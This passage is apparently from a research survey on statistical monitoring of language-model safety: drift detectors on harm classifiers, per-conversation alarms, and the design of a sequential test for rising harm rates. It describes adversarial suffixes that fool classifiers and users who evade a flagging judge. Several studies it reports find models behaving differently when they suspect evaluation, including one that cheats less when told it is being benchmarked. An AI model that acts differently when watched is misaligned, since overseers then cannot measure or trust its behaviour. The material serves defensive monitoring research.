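- harmful prompts in Singlish, a mixture of English with other languages spoken in Singapore
- harmful prompts inside long harmless texts
- real jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with a suffix that a computer had optimized to fool one of the classifiers

All 800 streams eventually set off an alarm. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the shift began and a parallel stream without a shift stayed silent. By that standard, the monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts, with a mean delay of 39.7 prompts for the shorter window. The failures were therefore all false alarms of some kind. Delays varied a lot by classifier and shift. Paraphrases took 28 prompts to detect with one of the small classifiers and 86 with ShieldGemma.

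Leong states that these figures measure the detection of an artificial change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. The reference prompts were harmless and the shifted ones mostly harmful, so a classifier that works perfectly will give much higher scores after the shift, and the monitor will quickly raise an alarm. If the classifier fails and scores the harmful prompts as safe, its scores will change little.

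Leong showed this in a smaller experiment that streamed 22 prompts to all four classifiers. The prompts had suffixes that had fooled DeBERTa, one of the small classifiers. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs. The monitor on Llama Guard's scores raised an alarm more often, in 14 of 40 runs, even though Llama Guard still classified most of the prompts as harmful.

Harmless variety in the prompts causes false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Calibrating the threshold on similarly mixed traffic should lower the rate, but the operator would have to know the mixture in advance.

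The monitor is also slow to detect small changes. In a simulation, it detected 80% of shifts only when at least 20% of prompts were shifted. A CuSum detector, which adds up evidence over time, reached the same detection rate with 4% of prompts shifted, but took about 930 prompts. In the chatbot example, where jailbreaks rise by four percentage points and triple the harm rate, the window-based monitor would probably raise no alarm.

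Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues make this kind of monitoring more sensitive by letting the bettor learn what has changed. Before each new text, the bettor proposes a function that should be higher after the suspected shift, such as a score for some topic. The bettor wins if the function's value on the new text exceeds its average on a fixed calibration set. A language model can propose the functions in words, so an alarm comes with a description of the change. This helps people judge whether the change is harmful.

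These adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false alarm level on three real datasets, including records from an AI system that writes clinical notes. The guarantee covers the average run length and holds only in the limit of a large calibration set, although 30 examples were enough in the experiments. The null hypothesis is still that nothing has changed, so better notes can set off the alarm as easily as worse ones.

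### Alarms about one conversation

Schirmer and colleagues want to stop a harmful answer or conversation before it ends. After each step, a separate model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the output so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm when this estimate first falls below a threshold $\lambda$, which the operator chooses using past conversations with known outcomes. For example, to flag at most 5% of safe conversations on average, an operator with 99 safe examples picks the highest threshold that flags no more than four of them. A stricter version keeps to the same limit with high probability instead of on average, and needs a lower threshold.

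They compared this rule with two monitors based on e-processes. At each step, both monitors estimate how many times more probable the scores so far would be in an unsafe conversation than in a safe one, a ratio similar to Wald's likelihood ratio. One raises an alarm when the ratio reaches $1/\alpha$, and the other uses a threshold calibrated on additional safe conversations.

One test used step-by-step math solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and Mistral 7B, which got 26% right. The others used single exchanges with harmful content and conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers.

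- **False alarms:** all the monitors kept to their limits, except that the one with the $1/\alpha$ threshold exceeded them on Mistral's solutions at limits of 5% and 10%. Its guarantee requires the true likelihood ratio, and the monitor has only an estimate.
- **Power:** no method won everywhere. The calibrated e-process detected the most unsafe multi-turn conversations, and the simple threshold did best on the single exchanges. The verifier mattered more than the method. With one trained for the task, power was close to 1, but with Llama Guard on the multi-turn conversations it stayed below 0.8.
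- **Delay:** the simple threshold flagged wrong math solutions about halfway through, and the e-process monitors flagged them much later. Each average covers only the cases that the method detected, so some of the difference may come from harder cases that the threshold missed.

The model's own confidence in its words takes less compute to use as a signal, but it performed much worse than the verifier. With a 30% false alarm rate allowed on Mistral's solutions, it detected about half of the wrong ones, while the verifier detected over 90%.

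The guarantee covers a safe conversation drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data, and does not show whether unsafe conversations are becoming more common. The table shows three days for a chatbot with 10,000 conversations a day and a monitor that detects 80% of unsafe ones. On the first two days, the monitor flags 5% of safe conversations. On the third, users take up a harmless new topic on which the verifier makes more errors, and the monitor flags 10% of safe conversations.

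| Day | Unsafe conversations | Correct alarms | False alarms | All alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Three times as much harm | 300 | 240 | 485 | 725 |
| Harmless new topic | 100 | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |

On the second day, harm has tripled and the guarantee still holds exactly. On the third, harm is the same as on the first day, but the guarantee has failed because the new conversations no longer resemble the calibration data. The method doesn't show that harm rose or that the guarantee failed, because the monitor restarts with each conversation and doesn't compare days. Counting alarms doesn't help much, because the most alarms occur on the third day, which had no extra harm.

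To detect drift, the operator would need a second test on the whole stream of conversations. This test would require either labels for a random sample of conversations or an assumption about false flags, and it couldn't stop any particular conversation.

### The age of the tested models

Most of these results come from old or small models. Richter and colleagues audited models from 2023 and 2024, using answers of at most 100 tokens (word pieces). Balachandran's language models were versions of Pythia, from 2023, with at most 1.4 billion parameters. Leong's larger classifiers date from 2024. Zhou, Xie and Liu used a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the judge for one set of questions, but it judged updates between versions of Llama and Mistral from 2023 and 2024. The most recent model whose own answers these studies monitored is Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025.

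The limits on false alarms don't depend on the model, so they also apply to newer models wherever their assumptions hold, but the speed of detection may differ. Fine-tuning on 50,000 harmful answers changes a model so drastically that a few hundred prompts are enough to detect the change. If an update instead raises the rate of a serious harm from 1 in 10,000 answers to 1 in 1,000, even an ideal one-sided test with zero tolerance needs about 4,800 prompts on average to detect it. Each prompt would be far more expensive to run and score if it set a long task, in which the model works for hours with software tools.

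## Designing a harmful-shift test for a language model safety property

Nobody seems to have published a sequential test that monitors a chatbot's live conversations for a rise in serious harm, although most of the components for one already exist. Suppose a company's chatbot has a million conversations a day. The safety property is the share of conversations in which the chatbot gives real help with a seriously harmful request, such as one for instructions to make a weapon. The company believes this happens in 1 conversation in 10,000 and wants an alarm if the rate exceeds 2 in 10,000.

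| Part | Choice | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One finished conversation per user per month, drawn at random | Proposal |
| Loss | 1 if the chatbot gave serious help at any point, 0 otherwise | Established form, but the company must define "serious" |
| Source sample | Real conversations replayed with the new model | One developer has tested it |
| Alarm line | A fixed ceiling of 2 in 10,000 | Established method; the number is a value judgment |
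| Labels | Human review of everything a judge flags and 1% of the rest | Established mathematics, untested for this use |
| Test | Betting, with a new bettor every month | Established mathematics, untested for this use |
| Response | A plan that the company fixes before launch | Proposal |

The unit is a whole conversation because a user may extract harmful help over many messages. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) also recommends following whole interactions instead of single answers. This choice means the rate can rise just because conversations get longer. The company also needs a rule for when a conversation is over, such as 24 hours without a message, and no label can arrive before then.

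The company can estimate the source rate by replaying old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with one OpenAI model, cut each off after a user's message and had the next model write the reply. The rates of misbehavior in these replies correlated strongly with the rates after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. That is good for a forecast, but the source rate and the alarm line here differ by only a factor of two. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was about 21 times too low. The model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations, compared with a predicted 1.7.

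One reason to prefer a fixed ceiling to a tolerance above the source rate is that uncertainty about the source rate raises the alarm threshold. Suppose a company labels 100,000 source conversations and finds ten harmful ones. The estimated rate is 1 per 10,000, but the 97.5% upper bound is 1.84 per 10,000, so a tolerance of 1 per 10,000 puts the threshold at 2.84 per 10,000. If the true rate rises to 4 per 10,000, the test needs about 176,000 labels, compared with 39,000 for a fixed ceiling of 2 per 10,000.

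The company should still look at its past rates before choosing the ceiling. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, perhaps partly because the company changed the model's instructions. If ordinary fluctuations cross the ceiling, the test will keep raising alarms that are correct but unhelpful. Converting the ceiling into a daily count also helps. At a million conversations a day, 2 in 10,000 means 200 seriously harmful conversations.

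The bettor's bets are tuned to a rate of 4 harmful conversations in 10,000. Each harmful conversation doubles the bettor's wealth, and each harmless one lowers it by 0.02%. To keep a long good period from delaying the alarm, a new bettor joins every month with a wealth of 1, and the alarm goes off when the bettors' total wealth reaches 120. By the earlier argument for restarted tests, false alarms are then at least about ten years apart on average. A threshold of 120 takes 1.6 times as many labels as the usual threshold of 20, but the calculations below use 20 for simplicity.

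After an alarm, the company could do anything from ordering more manual review to a full rollback, the range that *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* describes. Xie adds the option of suspending a single feature. The right choice depends on whether the model or its users have changed, and replaying conversations can help to find out. The company can take the harmful conversations behind the alarm, and have the current and the previous model each write 100 new replies to the same messages. If the previous model does much less harm, a rollback should help. If both do equally badly, the users have probably changed, and a rollback would achieve little. (The comparison flatters the previous model somewhat, because the current model's failures determined which conversations went into it.)

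### Rare harms

If the true rate is 4 in 10,000, the bettor's log wealth grows on average by

$$0.0004\ln\frac{0.0004}{0.0002}+0.9996\ln\frac{0.9996}{0.9998}\approx0.000077$$

per labeled conversation. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test therefore needs about

$$\frac{\ln 20}{0.000077}\approx39{,}000$$

labels, of which about 16 will be harmful. At five minutes per conversation, that is 3,250 hours of reading. For a harm a thousand times rarer, with the ceiling and the true rate scaled down to match, the test would need 39 million labels.

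The most promising remedy is to have people read mainly the conversations that a judge flags. The operator gives each conversation a known probability $\pi$ of review and bets on

$$Z=\frac{\xi}{\pi}\,\ell,$$

where $\xi$ is 1 if a person reviews the conversation and 0 otherwise. This is the reweighting from the discussion of scarce labels, but without the judge's predicted loss. $Z$ can't be negative, so the large negative values that limited the bets there don't arise.

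Suppose the judge flags 1% of harmless conversations, and people review everything it flags plus a random 1% of the rest. The table gives the approximate requirements at a true rate of 4 in 10,000, with the best constant bet in each case. In the last row, a new jailbreak that the judge doesn't recognize has caused the whole increase in harm.

| Labeling plan | Conversations screened | Human labels |
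|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sample | none | 39,000 |
| Flagged plus 1%, judge catches 90% of harm | 56,000 | 1,100 |
| Flagged plus 1%, judge misses the new harm | 2,500,000 | 50,000 |

With a good judge, the number of labels falls by a factor of 35. The test has to screen more conversations, but this hardly matters because they are plentiful. If the judge misses the new harm, the plan needs more labels than uniform sampling, because reviewers spend half of their time on flagged conversations that don't contain it. The best bet also differs between the two cases. The bet that suits a good judge would lose wealth in the last row, so the company should split each bettor's wealth between the two bets.

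*CELEUS* (2026) shows that unequal sampling can be combined with continual checking. It evaluates language models on a fixed pool of test questions, picks the questions where its predictions are least certain, and reweights the results to get an anytime-valid interval. This took 54% to 62% fewer labels than other methods to reach the same precision. The savings could be larger or smaller on a live stream with a harm as rare as this one.

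Developers already screen transcripts in stages, though to find incidents rather than to estimate a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases similar to those in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. An earlier search had missed one of the four because it left out some transcripts with internet access. To estimate a rate from such a search, reviewers would also need a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan did not flag.

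Another remedy is to count milder harms as well. Suppose serious harms have a loss of 1 and occur in 1 of 10,000 conversations, while moderate harms have a loss of 0.1 and occur in 20 of 10,000. The source risk is then 3 in 10,000, and the company sets the alarm threshold at 6 in 10,000. If both kinds of harm become four times as common, the test needs only about 3,100 labels to detect the change. But if only the serious harms quadruple, the risk rises to exactly 6 in 10,000, and the test will probably not raise an alarm. Severity weights therefore help when different harms rise together, as they might if safety training wears off, but they can hide a rise in a single serious harm.

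The company could also test for something more common that tends to precede the harm, such as conversations in which the chatbot begins to comply and then stops. If this happens in 1% of conversations, and the line is again twice that rate and the true rate four times it, about 380 labels are enough. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) uses this approach for psychological harm by detecting eight kinds of chatbot behavior that may contribute to it. But a precursor may not be a reliable sign of the harm. According to the paper, only separate long-term studies can show which patterns predict bad outcomes for users. A new model might also comply fully instead of stopping, which would make the precursor rarer as the harm increased.

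Researchers can also make a model produce rare outputs more often. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) steers sampling toward rare answers. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) cites work that uses this approach to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt, with less computation than plain sampling. That probability helps compare two models, but it doesn't measure how often users send the prompt, so it can't replace a sample of real traffic.

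### When the judge drifts

Without human labels, a company that monitors only the share of conversations the judge flags can mistake a small drift in the judge's false positive rate for a large rise in harm. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations is harmful at the source, and the judge flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1.0% of harmless ones. It then flags about 101 in 10,000, of which about one is harmful. If its false positive rate drifts to 1.1%, flags rise by 10 in 10,000, whereas a fourfold rise in real harm adds only 2.7. A new topic among users or an update to the judge could easily cause a drift of that size. A company that widened its tolerance enough to ignore the drift would also ignore a tenfold rise in serious harm, which adds about eight flags.

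Subtracting the expected number of false flags doesn't solve this. The company would have to know the false positive rate to within about 1 in 10,000, and measuring it that precisely takes nearly four million labeled harmless conversations. It would have to repeat the measurement whenever the judge or the traffic changed.

Human review of the flagged conversations removes false flags and takes about 101 labels per 10,000 conversations. The random sample of the other conversations corrects for harm that the judge misses. With both, the false alarm guarantee no longer depends on the judge, and the company can replace the judge during monitoring if it records each conversation's probability of review. A worse judge only makes the test slower. Schirmer and colleagues warn that monitors share their verifier's vulnerability to deliberate attack, which here would also slow the test.

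Human labels still contain the reviewers' own errors. If reviewers wrongly mark 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations as seriously harmful, the measured rate doubles. Few jobs have error rates that low, so a second person should check every conversation that the first one marks as harmful. This takes little work because there are so few of them, around 20 in the 56,000 conversations of the earlier example. Missed harms are harder to deal with. A reviewer without training in chemistry may not be able to tell whether a recipe for a poison would work, and a second reviewer with the same background won't notice either. Reviewers can also become stricter or more lenient over time. Occasionally having them relabel old conversations, without telling them which ones are old, would reveal this.

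### Users who adapt

People who want harmful help try different wordings and share what works, so conversations are not independent. The test is still valid because it requires only that the expected loss of the next conversation, given everything so far, stays within the ceiling. If a jailbreak spreads and pushes the expected loss above the ceiling, the alarm is correct.

The main risk from users adapting is that the test loses power. If the company bans users whose conversations the judge flags, the remaining users have a reason to find wordings it doesn't flag. The harm then moves to unflagged conversations, of which people review only 1%, as in the last row of the labeling table. A fall in the judge's flags after a wave of bans therefore doesn't show that harm has fallen. The company might move some of its labels from flagged conversations to the random sample.

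### Repeated conversations

A user who finds a working jailbreak tends to use it again, which causes the same problem as scoring one patient ten times in the earlier example. Suppose the overall rate of harmful conversations is exactly 2 in 10,000, but they always come in runs of five from the same user. If the test includes every conversation, a single run multiplies wealth by 32, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is about 44% instead of 5%.

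A small uniform sample largely avoids this problem because it rarely contains two conversations from the same person. Reviewing everything the judge flags brings the problem back. The design therefore samples one conversation per user per month before the judge screens any. Dropping the other conversations does little harm because the supply of conversations is not what limits the test.

Counting every user equally changes the property slightly. Someone who misuses the chatbot 50 times in a month counts no more than someone who has a single conversation. If a few heavy users could do most of the damage, the company should also track how many harmful conversations come from each account.

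Different users' conversations may still be related, for example after a jailbreak appears on a popular forum. The expected loss is then higher for everyone who comes next, so this dependence doesn't produce false alarms. Turns within a conversation can also be related. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, detections persisted across neighboring turns much more often than they would have if the turns had been independent. This doesn't affect the test either, because each conversation has only one loss.

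### Model updates during monitoring

Companies update their chatbots often, sometimes every week. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) studies models that keep learning after release and points out that an update changes both the model's confidence scores and how often it fails. A test calibrated on the old scores therefore loses its guarantee. The chatbot test, however, remains valid through any number of updates because it uses human labels and a fixed ceiling, and the bettor sets each stake in advance.

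If reviewers label 1,000 conversations a day from a uniform sample, collecting 39,000 labels takes 39 days. With weekly updates, those labels come from five or six versions of the model, so an alarm would show that the service has become too harmful but not which version is responsible. Labeling flagged conversations at a higher rate could shorten the collection to a day or two if the judge is good.

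It seems better to keep the monthly bettors running through small updates, and to run a comparison like the behavioral shift audit before each large one, than to start a separate test for every version. The error budgets of the separate tests would have to add up to 5%. With the schedule that Khosravi and Huo use for successive periods, the $j$-th version gets $6/(\pi^2j^2)$ of that total (here $\pi$ is the number 3.14). The first version's test needs about 45,000 uniform labels and the 52nd about 147,000, far more than a week of reviewing provides.

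### A source risk that the model influenced

A company may have measured the source rate with written test prompts. Models increasingly recognize such tests and may behave differently when they do. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

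A model sometimes behaves differently when it considers the possibility that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, in a small experiment that peralice calls very tentative. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53% of runs with the line and 57% without it.

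Evaluations can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was supposed to measure did, and a wrong description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. Developers may not know the direction of the bias for their own model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but offered little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior.

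For a monitor, overestimating the harm rate at launch is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose the real rate is 1 in 10,000, but the evaluation shows 4 in 10,000 and the company sets the alarm threshold at 5 in 10,000. Real harm could then quadruple without an alarm. If instead the real rate is 4 in 10,000, the evaluation shows 1, and the threshold is 2, the monitor raises an early alarm. The alarm is false because nothing has changed since launch, but the company learns from it that the evaluation missed three quarters of the harm.

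Replayed conversations reduce the problem. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of the model classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. For replayed conversations, this rate and two other measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes such replays in its list of alignment measurements.

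Another advantage of labels from deployment is that the company draws its sample after the conversations have ended, so the model can't behave better only in the ones that people will read. It might still behave well whenever its input suggests any kind of monitoring, but users would benefit from that too.

### What silence shows

If the test raises no alarm, the company has failed to reject the claim that the rate is at most 2 in 10,000, but it hasn't shown that the claim is true. Even if the true rate were 4 in 10,000, twice the ceiling, a test at the 5% level would have only about a 9% chance of raising an alarm within the first 10,000 uniformly sampled labels.

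To show that the rate is low, one has to reverse the null hypothesis. The company assumes that the rate is at least 2 in 10,000 and looks for evidence against that. If reviewers label 15,000 random conversations and find no serious harm, the probability of such a result at a rate of 2 in 10,000 would be

$$0.9998^{15{,}000}\approx5\%.$$

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2 in 10,000, provided that it chose the sample size of 15,000 in advance and looked at the results only once. A good model can easily fail this check. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding no harm in 15,000 conversations is only 22%.

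A bettor can also test the reversed null continually. With bets tuned to a harmful-conversation rate of 1 in 10,000, the bettor's wealth grows by about 0.01% after each harmless conversation and halves after each harmful one. The table shows when the 95% upper bound on the rate falls to 2 in 10,000.

| Harmful conversations found | Labels needed, one planned look | Labels needed, looking at any time |
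|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 24,000 | 37,000 |
| 2 | 31,000 | 44,000 |
| 5 | 53,000 | 65,000 |

If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, this bettor needs about 98,000 labels on average. If it is 1.5 in 10,000, the same bets slowly lose money, and a bettor who aims at that rate instead needs about 440,000 labels. Proving that a model's rate is below a limit can thus take much longer than detecting that it is well above the limit. Khosravi and Huo prove that, for small margins, halving the gap between the true risk and the limit roughly quadruples the number of labels that any valid test needs.

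Concentrating on flagged conversations doesn't help to certify that harm is rare, because people must also read enough unflagged conversations to rule out harm that the judge misses. If they review all flagged conversations and 1% of the rest, and find no harm, they still need about 1.5 million conversations and 30,000 labels to establish the bound of 2 in 10,000. A uniform random sample needs only 15,000 labels if the bettor stakes everything on finding no harm, though a single harmful conversation would then reduce the bettor's wealth to zero. A company that wants both fast alarms and a certificate should therefore plan for a larger random sample than the alarm alone requires.

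An anytime-valid upper bound could support a safety argument, such as one made to a regulator. A company could start with a small share of users and admit more once the bound falls below the limit, without setting the date in advance. Khosravi and Huo built a system on this principle for models such as a hospital's question-answering assistant, whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check. For each of several confidence cutoffs, the system tests the null hypothesis that releasing answers at that cutoff is unsafe, and it withholds those answers until it rejects the hypothesis.

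At a million conversations a day, a bound of 2 in 10,000 means fewer than 200 seriously harmful ones a day on average, and the company can then argue about how much damage those would do. The argument still depends on the reviewers' labels. With a constant stake, the bound covers the average rate since the test began, so a long good period can mask a recent rise, and the company should start a fresh test regularly. A bound of this size also provides little evidence about catastrophes. As Williams and colleagues note, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear even in a sample of a million.

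### Several properties on one error budget

The company probably also wants to monitor other harms, such as help with fraud or encouragement of self-harm. The simplest way is to divide the 5% false alarm rate equally among the properties. With $K$ properties, each bettor then has to reach a wealth of $20K$, so the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of $K$. The table assumes uniform sampling and the same rates as before for every property.

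| Properties | Required wealth | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 39,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 69,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 128,000 |

Reviewers can label each conversation for all properties at once, so testing a hundred properties takes about two and a half times as many conversations as testing one. The number of definitions a reviewer can apply reliably is more likely to be the limit than the number of conversations. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories and used a separate automated grader for each.

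The shares don't have to be equal. Common harms need few labels, so the company can give most of the budget to the rare ones. It can also average the wealth of all the bettors and raise a general alarm when the average reaches 20. This is valid however the properties depend on one another. It is never slower than the equal split, since one bettor with a wealth of $20K$ is enough to bring the average to 20, and it is faster if several harms rise together. But a general alarm doesn't identify which harm has increased.

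For the reversed null, the company may not have to divide the 5% error budget. Suppose it makes only one claim, that all 20 properties are below their limits, and waits to make it until all 20 tests have reached a wealth of 20. The claim is false only if at least one property is above its limit, and the test for that property has at most a 5% chance of ever certifying it. If the company instead publishes a separate certificate for each property as it passes, it has to divide the 5% by 20 to limit the chance that any of them is wrong.
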